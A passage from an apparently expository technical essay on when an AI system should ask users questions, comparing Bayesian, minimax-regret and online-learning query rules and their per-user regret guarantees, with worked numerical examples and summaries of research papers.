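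### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can respond that the assistant is already doing as well as anyone could. If 90% of users want short answers, giving short answers to everybody who hasn't replied minimises the expected number of errors, and an average of 1.82 errors in 20 requests is good. This is correct as a claim about averages when the prior matches the population. Gustafson states the corresponding result for estimation, that no method has a lower average squared error than Bayesian estimation with a prior equal to nature's.

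The claim also holds when the prior is somewhat wrong. Russo and Van Roy (2013) show in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* that the average regret is at most the regret expected under the assumed prior times the largest ratio of a true probability to an assumed one. If the assistant assumes a 90/10 split and the real one is even, the largest ratio is 0.5/0.1, or 5. The limit is then 5 × 1.82 = 9.1, exactly what the average user would lose.

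They add that a low average limits how many people can do badly. By Markov's inequality, at most one user in ten can belong to a type whose expected regret is at least ten times the average. The average here is 1.82, and one user in ten does lose ten times that, or 18.2. The inequality is correct, but it allows the outcome that a per-user bound is meant to prevent.

The reply is persuasive for a designer who doesn't know which user will arrive next, but less so for a user who wants detailed answers, because that user's expected regret is 18.2 whatever happens to the other 90%. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) lists the optimality of the Bayesian design among the "myths" of its field, because a design with the best average over the prior can do worse than others in particular scenarios.

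A Bayesian can still protect the worst-off users by choosing a different prior. Russo and Van Roy observe that Bayesian regret and worst-case regret can differ much only if regret varies a lot across hypotheses. They suggest giving more prior weight to the worst cases to get good worst-case performance, an idea statisticians call a least favourable prior. For our assistant, this means acting as if the types were equally common and tossing a coin until the user replies, which brings every user's expected regret to 9.1.

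That trade does much more harm than good in the 90/10 example. Out of every ten users, nine suffer 9.1 extra errors each, about 82 in total, so that the tenth can avoid 9.1. Even someone who cares strongly about the worst-off might reject it. The Bayesian is right that acting on the posterior is usually sensible with so few answers.

It would be far better to ask each user once, after the first request. The minority's regret would then be 1, and the average regret would fall by 1.72 errors. A Bayesian who could choose when to ask would therefore also ask here, provided that answering a question bothers a user less than 1.72 wrong answers would.

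But a Bayesian who chooses questions to get the best average result may decide not to ask at all. The 2019 survey of bandit problems cites a classic result that when later rewards count for less than earlier ones, even the optimal Bayesian policy can fail to learn which option is better. Suppose that in our example only 1% of users want detailed answers. A question after the first request would save each of them 19 errors, or 0.19 per user on average. If answering it bothers each user as much as 0.2 errors would, the best policy on average is to ask nobody. The 10,000 users who want detailed answers then get the wrong kind on all 20 requests. To protect them, the designer has to impose a per-user bound as a separate requirement.

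## When to ask: query rules that come with regret bounds

Our assistant asks a question with probability 0.01 after every decision, regardless of what it knows about the user or how much the user could lose. A better rule would save questions for decisions where an answer could prevent a loss. Several such rules have regret bounds, but most of these bounds rely on one person answering questions for a long time.

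### Asking at random

Random questions have one advantage: they support a guarantee even if every hypothesis is wrong. In *label-efficient prediction*, a problem that Helmbold and Panizza proposed, a learner makes a decision and finds out what would have been right only if it asks. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, proved matching upper and lower bounds for this problem. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, give the algorithm. It starts with a weight of 1 for each of M experts and repeats these steps at every decision:

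1. Draw an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow it.
2. With probability q, ask what the right choice was.
3. After an answer, multiply each expert's weight by exp(−η × loss / q), where η is a positive learning rate. Without an answer, leave the weights alone.

Dividing by q corrects for the missing answers. At q = 0.01, each observed loss counts a hundredfold, which on average makes up for the 99 losses that the learner never sees. If Q = kq is the expected number of answers, then with a suitable η

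expected regret ≤ k · √(2 ln M / Q)

This holds for any sequence of right answers, including one that no expert predicts well. The lower bound for two experts is 0.14 · k/√Q, so no other algorithm can do much better in general. For larger M, the lower bound also grows with √(ln M).

The proof of the lower bound uses a hypothetical user for whom one kind of answer is right slightly more than half the time, with probability ½ + 1/(4√Q). Q answers are too few to show reliably which kind that is. When Q = 1, the probability is ¾. An assistant that trusts the single answer it gets picks the worse kind with probability ¼, and then loses an average of ½ per decision compared with the better kind. Its expected loss is therefore 0.125 per decision, or 2.5 over 20 decisions, which is slightly less than the general formula gives.

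| Answers from a user with 20 requests | Upper bound, 2 experts | Upper bound, 1,000 experts | Lower bound, 2 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5 | 74.3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 33.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 23.5 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 5.3 | 16.6 | 0.6 |

The upper bound is vacuous for a user who answers once, even with two experts, because it falls below k only when kq > 2 ln M. The Bayesian bound has almost the same condition, kq > log₂(1/p), so dropping the assumption that the truth is on the list hardly changes how many answers are needed for a meaningful guarantee. But the guarantee then improves more slowly, since four times as many answers only halve the bound. If some expert is always right, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's bound improves to the order of ln(Mk)/q, much like the Bayesian one.

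These are also bounds on expected regret. For two experts, the bound that holds with 95% probability is vacuous until the user has answered more than 230 questions.

The bound on regret per decision depends on Q and not on k, so it doesn't improve for a user who stays longer but gives no more answers. Pooling all users' answers does lower the bound on total regret. If the assistant runs one copy of the algorithm for all its users, with the 1,000 rules from the earlier example and 200,000 answers, total regret is at most about 166,000 over 20 million decisions. That averages 0.17 per user, but the bound still allows 8,300 people to get the wrong kind of answer every time.

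Questions can become extremely rare in the long run. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that average regret can tend to zero as long as the number of questions grows faster than log k × log log k, which is only about 86 when k is one million decisions. This is also a limit theorem, so it gives no guarantee at k = 20.

A question asked before the decision is more useful, because the learner can act on the answer immediately. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024) studies questions that reveal the best action for the current decision, as when a platform sends a post to a human moderator instead of letting software judge it. If the learner gets no other feedback, the best achievable regret with Q questions over T decisions is of order T/√Q or T²/Q², whichever is smaller. The second is smaller once Q exceeds roughly T to the power ⅔.

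The improvement comes from decisions where the learner asks a question and then does better than the best fixed strategy, which offsets its losses on other decisions. For 20 decisions, two options and ten questions, Russo and colleagues' theorem limits regret to 5.5, compared with 7.4 in the table. But the learner would then ask a question before handling half of the user's requests.

### Asking when the hypotheses disagree

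A learner has no reason to ask a user about length if all its remaining hypotheses recommend a short answer, but if two of them disagree, the user's reply will rule out at least one. In 2008, Li, Littman and Walsh built a theory of such learners, called *knows what it knows*. The learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know", in which case it may see the correct answer. A guarantee in this framework limits how often the learner says "I don't know".

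If users answer truthfully and one of the M hypotheses is correct, the assistant can avoid all mistakes by asking before any decision on which the remaining hypotheses disagree. Each answer rules out at least one hypothesis, so it asks at most M − 1 questions. In the running example, it asks each user one question before their first request and incurs no regret.

This bound holds for each user from the first decision, and none of the random rules provides such a bound. The assistant may need to ask more questions when there are more hypotheses. With ten kinds of request and 1,024 utilities, it would ask each user up to ten questions, one for each kind.

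Such certainty takes more questions when users make errors in their answers. Suppose the two types are equally common, users choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, and the better kind of answer has utility 1 and the worse kind 0. To be 95% sure of a user's type, the assistant needs one kind of answer to lead by three choices, which takes about six questions on average. If the two kinds differ in utility by only 0.1, it needs a lead of 30 and about 540 questions. Yet giving that user the wrong kind would lower their total utility by at most 2 over 20 requests. An assistant that asks until the disagreement is gone will therefore ask the most questions about choices that make little difference to the user.

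*Selective sampling* softens the rule by making a question more likely when the hypotheses are more evenly split. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) applies this idea to weighted experts without assuming that any expert is perfect. If one expert is better than the others by an average margin of Δ, the method needs roughly √k/Δ² answers over k decisions. In the worst case it may ask about a constant fraction of decisions, but its regret is still of the best possible order.

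In Castro and colleagues' simulations with 225 experts and 50,000 decisions, the method asked far fewer questions than one that saw every answer, and had only slightly more regret. It can save fewer questions over short periods. For example, with 20 decisions and a margin of 0.5, √k/Δ² is already about 18.

### The gap between best and second best

*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) deals with noisy comparisons between options whose value depends on the request, which neither of the results above covers. At each decision, the learner sees the context, picks two actions and decides whether to ask an expert which is better. The expert's answers may follow the Bradley–Terry model. Regret counts the loss from both actions, like the strong regret in the tutor experiments.

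The learner starts with a class of *preference functions*, each describing how strongly the expert would prefer any action to any other in any context. It keeps the functions that fit the expert's past answers well enough and finds the action each one ranks highest. If this is the same action for all of them, the learner takes it without asking. Otherwise, it picks two of these actions and asks the expert to compare them.

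Let Δ be the smallest margin by which the best action beats any other in any context. Let d be the *eluder dimension* of the class, which measures roughly how many answers can each remain hard to predict from the earlier ones. For linear functions it is about the number of features. Over T decisions, and ignoring logarithmic factors, Sekhari and colleagues prove that

regret is of order min(√T, d/Δ)

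queries are of order min(T, d²/Δ²)

The algorithm doesn't need to be given the gap Δ or estimate it, because it asks only when surviving functions disagree about the best action. Suppose a surviving function ranks action b highest when action a is really best. Under the true function, a is preferred to b by at least Δ, while under the surviving one a isn't preferred to b at all, so the two functions differ by at least Δ. Every question is therefore about a context where surviving functions still differ that much. Each answer narrows these differences, and once they are all below Δ, the functions agree on the best action everywhere and the questions stop.

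If the gap is very small, the algorithm could go on asking questions indefinitely, so it also keeps a running estimate of its regret. When the estimate passes a threshold of order √T, the algorithm chooses its actions more conservatively. This keeps regret at order √T whatever Δ is, but does not limit the number of questions.

Δ is a minimum over all contexts, so a single kind of request can make the bound d/Δ too large to be useful. This happens when short and detailed answers to that request are almost equally good, even though users then barely care which one they get.

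The constants are also too large to give a useful guarantee to someone with 20 requests. The algorithm drops a function when its squared differences from earlier predictions add up to more than a threshold. For the squared loss that Sekhari and colleagues discuss, with T = 20 and a 5% chance of failure, their formula gives a threshold above 1,900. Each answer can add at most 4, so no function can drop out before about 480 answers. Until then, the algorithm asks whenever the initial functions disagree. A less cautious threshold might work well in practice, but the theorem wouldn't cover it.

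The theorem therefore suits a long run with one expert. Treating all users as that expert makes T large but requires a single function to predict everyone's preferences from what the assistant can see. If two users look identical to the assistant but want opposite things, their disagreement counts as noise. Adding each user's identity to the context solves that problem but raises d to at least a million, and the bound on queries then exceeds the number of decisions.

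### Choosing whom to ask

Sometimes another person can judge an answer better than the person who receives it. For example, a student may not be able to tell whether a proof is sound when a teacher can. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) introduces *hidden-utility bandits*, in which the system decides when to ask and which of several teachers to consult.

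At each step, the system either pulls one of several arms or asks a teacher. An arm produces an item, whose utility the system earns but cannot see. A teacher compares two items, and has a known cost and a known reliability, the β of the Bradley–Terry model. In the simplest example, the first arm produces an apple with utility 8 and the second a banana with utility 2. The system tries both, uses one turn to ask an expert teacher which fruit is better, and pulls the first arm from then on.

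How much to pay for a good teacher's answer depends on how many answers from a worse teacher it replaces. When two options differ by 1, one answer from a teacher with β = 4 is right 98% of the time. A teacher with β = 1 needs about six answers to provide 95% confidence, as calculated above, so the better teacher is worth up to about six times the price per answer.

Freedman and colleagues treat the choice of when to ask as a planning problem. Their algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the possible utilities and searches through sequences of arms and questions for one with high expected utility. They tested it on a system that recommends conferences to a PhD student and can consult professors whose judgment ranges from random to highly accurate. The algorithm did better than methods that ask only during a fixed initial period, and choosing a specific professor to ask worked better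 than asking professors in general.

The paper also derives upper and lower bounds on the number of questions needed to recover the utilities with high confidence. These bounds are about the system's beliefs, so they don't limit what a user loses while the system is learning. The planner optimizes only the average over its prior, which doesn't give a per-user guarantee either.

A more basic obstacle is that the teachers all share one utility function and differ only in how reliably they report it. Other users don't fit this description, because they may want different things. Freedman and colleagues deliberately exclude such disagreements about values. Their framework suits a single user with several advisers who understand that user's interests.

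### Mistakes that cannot be undone

So far, a wrong answer has caused a loss of at most 1, and the assistant could do better next time. An agent that deletes a user's files or recommends a dangerous combination of drugs may not get another chance. Suppose an agent has a 1% risk of causing irreparable harm at each of 10,000 decisions. Its average loss per decision is 0.01, but its chance of avoiding such harm in all of them is about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

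Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore multiply payoffs instead of adding them. The payoff μₜ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at decision t, given that none has happened yet, so the product over all T decisions is the probability of avoiding it altogether. The agent can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. Then

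regret = product of the mentor's payoffs − product of the agent's payoffs

The aim is for both this total and the share of decisions on which the agent asks to go to zero as T grows. Requiring the total to vanish is much stricter than requiring the average to vanish. Plaut and colleagues point out that driving Nash regret, which uses a geometric mean, to zero makes only the average chance of catastrophe vanish. An agent with a 0.1% risk at each of 1,000 decisions has a geometric mean of 0.999 but only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

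The aim is provably unattainable in general. In the worst case, an agent's regret goes to 1 as the share of decisions on which it asks goes to zero, which means it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 30,000 sections, and the agent makes a million decisions and asks 1,000 questions. It never asks about at least 97% of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. If the risk of a wrong action averages 1 in 120,000, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2%.

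An agent can succeed if two further conditions hold. The first is *local generalisation*, which means that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. More precisely, the payoffs differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the situations. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn by ordinary online methods.

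A policy class is simple enough if its *Littlestone dimension* is finite. This is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when some policy in the class is right. A finite *VC dimension* also suffices if no small set of situations is too likely to occur. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations in which the class allows every combination of two actions.

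The algorithm asks the mentor at random to learn which policy the mentor follows, using the method that Russo and colleagues analysed. It also asks before taking an action if the current situation is far from every earlier one in which the mentor took that action. The random questions keep mistakes rare. The distance rule limits the harm from each mistake, because the agent acts alone only when the mentor has taken the same action in a similar situation.

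If n numbers describe each situation, then over T decisions regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to logarithmic and other factors. Both regret and the rate of questions go to zero, but very slowly. Setting every constant to 1 gives an idea of the scale. With n = 1, the regret bound becomes informative after about 90 decisions, but the bound on questions stays above one per decision for about 40 million. With n = 7, the number of features in the tutor experiments, these figures rise to about 10²⁷ and 10⁶⁵ decisions.

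A single user's 20 requests are too few for the theorem to be useful, but one mentor could answer for all the users. Plaut and colleagues prove that the ordinary sum of losses also goes to zero at the same rate. If the mentor is always safe, no decision can have negative regret, so a bound on the total over all users is also a bound for each of them. This bound shrinks as the number of decisions increases, whereas most bounds on the total grow and so don't protect individual users.

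It does require one fixed policy that is right for everybody, though the policy may depend on a description of the user. A pharmacist can plausibly provide such a policy for dangerous drug combinations, but nobody can provide one for answer length if users who have the same description prefer different lengths.

### From safety to good performance

An agent that never does anything is safe but useless. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025) proves that an algorithm with the safety guarantee above also earns almost as much reward as the mentor. This holds in any Markov decision process where similar situations have similar consequences, including those with traps the agent can never escape. If A is the bound on the sum of safety losses, regret in reward is at most (T + 1) · A.

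The proof relies on the algorithm observing only the mentor's actions, never its own payoffs. The algorithm's guarantee therefore holds for every suitable payoff function at once. If the payoff is the reward itself, the guarantee implies that the agent's actions are nearly as good as the mentor's in the situations the agent reaches. If the payoff is the probability of moving into any given set of situations, it implies that the agent ends up in nearly the same situations as the mentor.

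Multiplying by T + 1 turns a bound that shrinks like T^(−1/3) into one that grows like T^(2/3). This guarantee is much weaker, because only the average regret goes to zero and each individual is no longer protected. The algorithm also needs a reliable measure of how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues compare this to perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs, which they call "a very unsolved problem".

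Vanessa Kosoy proposed an earlier approach, *delegative inverse reinforcement learning*, in 2017. The agent knows neither its environment nor the reward function, but it can delegate any decision to an advisor who knows both. Delegating helps the agent both learn what the advisor values and avoid traps. In Kosoy's later work on delegative reinforcement learning, discussed above, the agent observes rewards itself.

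Plaut and colleagues object that the regret bound in Kosoy's 2019 paper describes what happens as the agent gives more weight to the future, not as time passes, so it doesn't imply that average regret goes to zero. They add that computing the Bayesian posterior is intractable without strong assumptions, and that Kosoy assumes finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. The first objection matters less to a user with 20 requests, because a guarantee in either limit is of little use to them. An agent that discounts each later step by 5% looks roughly 20 steps ahead, and Kosoy's guarantee becomes strong only as that discount approaches zero.

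### When nobody is there to ask

Sometimes no mentor is available, or none can reply in time. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) let the agent abstain instead. At each decision, it either abstains and receives a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy and receives a reward of at most 1, which may be arbitrarily negative. The policy is known to work in one familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from there. The agent sees the reward only when it follows the policy.

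Standard bandit algorithms try every option at least once, which can be disastrous here. Liaw and Plaut show that an agent that always acts on its first decision can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. But if every situation is extremely unfamiliar, even a cautious agent has no safe way to find out whether acting would be beneficial, and no algorithm can make average regret go to zero.

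Their algorithm draws a trusted region of radius ln T around the familiar situation and abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cells and acts in each one until the results show that doing so is harmful. When situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, average regret goes to zero. With one feature, regret inside the region is of order T^(2/3) · (ln T)².

For 20 decisions, that expression is about 66, while an agent that always abstains can lose at most 20. With all constants set to 1, the bound doesn't beat permanent abstention until about 24 million decisions. But the trusted region protects a user starting with the first decision. At T = 20 its radius is about 3, or 3.4 with the cells at its edge, so no single action can have an expected reward below −3.4L. The radius grows with T, so an agent that plans for a million decisions accepts expected losses about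 four times as large from a single action.

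## Questioning one user by minimax regret

Many of the query rules above have bounds that are informative only after thousands of decisions. A user willing to answer questions before the first decision can get a guarantee much sooner. After each answer, the system works out which utility functions the user could still have. It then calculates the most that the user could lose under any of them if the questions stopped now. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) presents a questioning method based on this calculation, which requires no prior.

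### The worst case that the answers still allow

Let U be the set of utility functions consistent with the user's answers so far, and X the set of available options. The *pairwise maximum regret* of option x with respect to option y is the most that the user could lose by getting x instead of y:

R(x, y, U) = max over u in U of [u(y) − u(x)]

The *maximum regret* of x is its loss against the worst such rival:

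MR(x, U) = max over y in X of R(x, y, U)

*Minimax regret* is the lowest maximum regret that any option has:

MMR(U) = min over x in X of MR(x, U)

The system recommends an option that attains this minimum. If the true utility function is in U, the user loses at most MMR(U) from one decision and at most k × MMR(U) from k decisions among the same options. The system can calculate this per-user regret bound while the user is still there.

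In the running example, minimax regret is 1 until the user replies, which makes the bound vacuous, and 0 afterwards.

A bound in units of utility requires information about how strongly the user prefers one option to another. Boutilier and colleagues point out that a ranking alone can't show how far an option falls short of the best. They therefore mostly use *bound queries*, which ask whether a utility is above some number q. The system can ask this as a choice between an option and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability q and the worst otherwise.

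### Three options and one unknown weight

Suppose a product's utility is w × quality + (1 − w) × cheapness, where w is between 0 and 1 and differs from user to user. Option A has quality 1 and cheapness 0, B has quality 0 and cheapness 1, and C has 0.6 of each. A's utility is then w, B's is 1 − w, and C's is 0.6 for every user. The formula fixes the utility scale, so simple comparisons are enough here.

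| Option | Maximum regret before any question | Maximum regret if the user prefers A to B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Before the user answers any questions, C is the safest choice. Its worst cases are w = 1, where A is better by 0.4, and w = 0, where B is better by the same amount. If the user says they prefer A to B, w must be at least 0.5, and A becomes the safest choice. Its worst case is then w = 0.5, where C is better by 0.1.

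A system that maximised guaranteed utility instead would still recommend C, because C is certain to give 0.6 and A might give only 0.5. The user could then lose 0.4. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) compared questions designed for these two aims on random data, and each kind did better on the measure it was designed for.

### Choosing the next question

The system stops asking questions when minimax regret falls to a tolerance the designer sets. In the example, comparing A with B is enough to reach a tolerance of 0.1. If the tolerance is 0, the system continues until it has found an option guaranteed to be the user's best.

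One way to reduce minimax regret is to ask about the parameter with the widest range of possible values and halve that range. If the utility function has n parameters and the initial ranges allow a regret of at most m, this *halve largest gap* rule brings minimax regret down to ε within n log₂(m/ε) questions. That number is finite but can be large. In a car-rental problem with 150 parameters, each halving of the regret bound can take 150 questions, many of them about cars that no company offers.

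With the *current-solution* heuristic, the system only asks the user to compare the option it would recommend now with the rival that could make the user regret it most. In the example, the user compares C with A (or with B, which could cause equal regret). If the user prefers A, w is at least 0.6 and A is certainly best. If the user prefers C, w is at most 0.6. B then has the lowest maximum regret, 0.2, and comparing B with C shows which option is best.

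The best first question depends on the tolerance. After one answer, the maximum regret is at most 0.1 if the system compares A with B, and at most 0.2 if it compares C with A. But to reach 0, a system that starts with A and B always needs a second question, while one that starts with C and A needs 1.6 questions on average if all values of w are equally common.

Boutilier and colleagues tested the heuristic on simulated users who always answered correctly. In the car-rental problem, average minimax regret fell from 18% of the best achievable utility to under 2% after 80 questions, and to almost zero within 160. In a real-estate problem, it fell from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions. The strategy of halving the largest gap reduced regret much more slowly in both problems. Hardly anyone would answer 80 questions to rent a car, though someone buying a house might answer 120.

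The system asks many of these questions to prove that an option it has already found is good. *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility* (Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani, 2010) tests simulated buyers who use features with a personal meaning, such as a "safe" car. With about 2,100 feasible products, the best strategy took about 12 questions to halve minimax regret, but the buyer's actual loss had fallen to about 2% of its initial level after only 10. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) reports the same pattern for sequences of decisions. The system found a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions but needed more to prove this.

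### Questions with the highest expected value

A Bayesian system starts from a prior over utility functions, perhaps one learned from other users. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, stop asking when the *expected* loss from the recommendation falls below a threshold. They choose each question by its *expected value of information*, which is how much the answer should improve the decision:

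EVOI = sum over answers of P(answer) × [max over x of E(u(x) given the answer)] − max over x of E(u(x))

Suppose every value of w in the three-option example is equally likely. If the system asks nothing, its best choice is C, with an expected utility of 0.6. Asking the user to compare A with B raises this to 0.75, and asking them to compare C with A raises it to 0.74, so the system asks about A and B. A second question would then add only 0.01. If the burden of answering outweighs that gain, a Bayesian system stops, although the user could still lose 0.1. A minimax system that tolerates a loss of at most 0.05 would continue.

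Given the same correct answers and the same threshold, a Bayesian system never needs to stop later than a minimax one, because expected loss can't exceed maximum regret. It avoids the most questions when the prior is concentrated, but it may then ask none and fail every user with a rare taste, as in the earlier example, where only 1% of users wanted detailed answers. Boutilier and colleagues describe a good expected result as "of cold comfort" to such a user. They report that clients of automated procurement systems wanted a guaranteed limit on the savings they might be missing.

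The Bayesian also has a good objection, which is that under minimax regret, adding an option that the system doesn't recommend can change which of the others it does recommend. For the user who preferred C to A, B was safest, with a maximum regret of 0.2. If an option D with quality 1 and cheapness 0.55 is added, the maximum regrets become 0.42 for B, 0.40 for C and 0.45 for D, so the recommendation moves from B to C. Expected utility doesn't have this problem, because adding D doesn't change the expected utilities of B and C.

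Choosing one question at a time can also go wrong. Craig Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) describes the strategy of Chajewska and colleagues as myopic, since it values each question as if it were the last. Suppose 90% of our assistant's users want short answers, and users choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. One vote for a detailed answer lowers the probability that the user wants short answers only to 0.77, and the assistant's choice changes only after three such votes in a row. The first question therefore has an expected value of zero, and a myopic assistant never asks it. Yet asking three questions before the first request would prevent 0.43 wrong answers per user on average.

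Boutilier and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using probabilities to choose the questions and minimax regret to make the decisions. The prior then affects how many questions a user has to answer, but the regret bound holds whatever the prior is.

### When the user gives a wrong answer

The bound is valid only if every answer is correct. Suppose a user with w = 0.2 misclicks and chooses A over B. With β = 4, the Bradley–Terry model gives this an 8% probability. The system recommends A with a calculated maximum regret of 0.1, but the user loses 0.6 compared with B. If the system then asks the user to compare A with C, the user correctly picks C. The system calculates that w is between 0.5 and 0.6 and that C is certainly best, but B is better for this user by 0.2.

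Boutilier and colleagues note that their strategies never ask a question whose answer could contradict earlier answers. This keeps U from becoming empty, but it also prevents the system from detecting the user's mistakes. Repeating an important question would expose some errors, but the user would have to answer more questions.

A Bayesian system can instead allow for error in every answer. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard, 2020) adapts the current-solution heuristic to do this. The method replaces pairwise maximum regret with the average of max(0, u(y) − u(x)) over the posterior. The system then asks the user to compare the option that does best on this measure with its strongest rival.

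They tested the method on choosing a bundle from 100 items under a weight limit, with five objectives of unknown importance. In 50 simulated problems, 24% of the answers were wrong. From the sixth question on, the Bayesian method's recommendation had at least 95% of the best possible utility in three quarters of the problems. An ordinary minimax method stopped after fewer questions because it treated wrong answers as certain, but it never exceeded 94%, and in three quarters of the problems it reached at most 90%.

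Ignoring the chance that a reply is mistaken can still be better for a minority. In the 90/10 example with β = 1, an assistant that asks once and believes the reply has an expected regret of 5.4 over 20 requests for either type of user. The myopic Bayesian assistant never asks, so its regret is 0 for a majority user and 20 for a minority user. Averaged over all users, the Bayesian assistant has the lower regret, at 2 compared with 5.4.

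### Finding the answer that one user likes best

Language models can write a catalogue's options on demand. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called UserAlign. A user asks a question such as what to cook for dinner, and the model generates a pool of 20 responses. UserAlign then looks for the response this user would like best by asking them to compare responses.

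A pretrained model turns each response into a list of numbers, 64 for text or 512 for images. UserAlign assumes that the user's utility is a weighted sum of these numbers and keeps a set of weights that are still plausible. It repeats these steps:

1. Find the weights that best explain the user's choices so far, and take the response with the highest utility under them as the candidate.
2. Search all plausible weights and all other responses for the combination under which the candidate loses most. Call this loss B.
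3. If B is at most ε, stop and give the user the candidate. Otherwise, ask the user to compare it with the rival from step 2.

B is the candidate's maximum regret, so this is close to the current-solution heuristic, except that the candidate is the response that currently looks best, which may not be the safest one.

Pădurean and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final response is within ε of the best in the pool. The theorem allows for Bradley–Terry noise, but it requires a very cautious set of plausible weights. With 64 numbers per response and δ = 0.05, their formula excludes no weights before about 450 answers. In the experiments, this cautious version usually reached the limit of 199 questions.

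The practical version assumes that users never err and discards any weights that contradict an answer. The theorem doesn't cover this version. If the user is consistent and the weighted-sum model is right, B is still a valid bound, as in the method of Boutilier and colleagues.

Pădurean and colleagues tested it on users simulated by a language model. The win rate below is how often the user preferred the chosen response to the model's default one. Two responses can differ in utility by up to 3, so ε = 0.5 is a fairly loose tolerance.

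| Task | Pool size | Questions, ε = 0.5 | Win rate | Questions, ε = 0 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 20 | 11.4 | 100% | 19.1 | 98.7% |
| Travel | 20 | 11.6 | 94.7% | 20.7 | 100% |
| Images | 40 | 34.1 | 86.0% | 49.3 | 94.7% |
| Benchmark of specialist preferences | 20 | 5.0 | 84.8% | 21.1 | 96.3% |

The results for ε = 0 are less impressive than they look, because a consistent user can find the best of 20 responses in 19 comparisons by keeping the winner each time, with no model of their taste. For 40 images, this takes 39 comparisons, ten fewer than UserAlign needed. The method is useful when it can stop early or when the pool is large. With 1,000 food responses, its win rate was 90.7% after 10 questions and 96.7% after 20. But a win shows only that the response beat the default, and it may still be much worse for the user than the best one in the pool.

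The method also worked with people. In a study with 960 participants, those who followed their own tastes in food preferred UserAlign's choice to the default 85.8% of the time after 10 comparisons, versus 76.7% when the comparisons were chosen at random. For images, the rates after 20 comparisons were 82.4% and 79.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Every session had a fixed number of comparisons, so the study didn't test the stopping rule.

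UserAlign starts afresh with each request. At 10 comparisons per request, someone with 20 requests would have to make 200.

### Learning a profile that lasts

*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) presents a Bayesian alternative called AMPLe. It learns a reusable profile of the weights a user gives to attributes such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Existing scoring models rate each response on these attributes. AMPLe starts with a uniform prior over all profiles.

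The method picks the comparison whose outcome is most uncertain, ideally one where both answers have a probability of 50%. It then multiplies the probability of each profile that agrees with the user's answer by 1 − γ and of each profile that disagrees by γ, and rescales. With γ = 0.1, one wrong answer lowers the true profile's probability ninefold relative to the profiles that agree with that answer, but later answers can reverse this.

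Questions chosen to narrow down the user's weights, rather than to find the best option, can be wasteful. In the three-option example, a system that chooses questions this way would keep narrowing the range of w even after establishing that it lies between 0.6 and 1, although A is best throughout that range. The expected value of information and the minimax regret would both be zero there.

In simulations with four attributes, AMPLe's estimates converged within 20 questions when users made no errors and within 40 when they made some. In another test, 76% of the time, users preferred responses based on AMPLe's profiles to responses based on profiles learned with the same update rule but from random questions. If a user's priorities stay the same, the answers to 20 questions can be reused for all later requests. Oh and colleagues assume stable priorities, but concede that real preferences may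 shift with the situation.

Their guarantee is asymptotic. They prove that the probability of an error larger than any given ε tends to zero as answers accumulate. They suspect that convergence is exponential but don't prove a rate, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a user who has answered 20 questions. A minimax system can calculate the most that user could lose, provided that all 20 answers were correct.

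## Sharing data between users with a guarantee for every group

Methods that learn from one user at a time need ten or more answers from each person, and few people give that many. Users who want the same things could split the work, so that each answers a little and all benefit. But the system starts without information about who wants the same things, and some users may lie. *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) presents an algorithm that shares data between users and still has a regret bound for every group. Christiano's 2017 dissertation adds versions that use friendships between users or need less feedback.

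### The model

There are N users and M experts. Each expert is a fixed strategy, like one of the 1,000 rules in our earlier example. In each round, one user needs a decision, and the algorithm picks an expert, possibly at random, and follows it. The user then sees the loss that each expert would have caused and can post these losses on a public board. A dishonest user can post any numbers.

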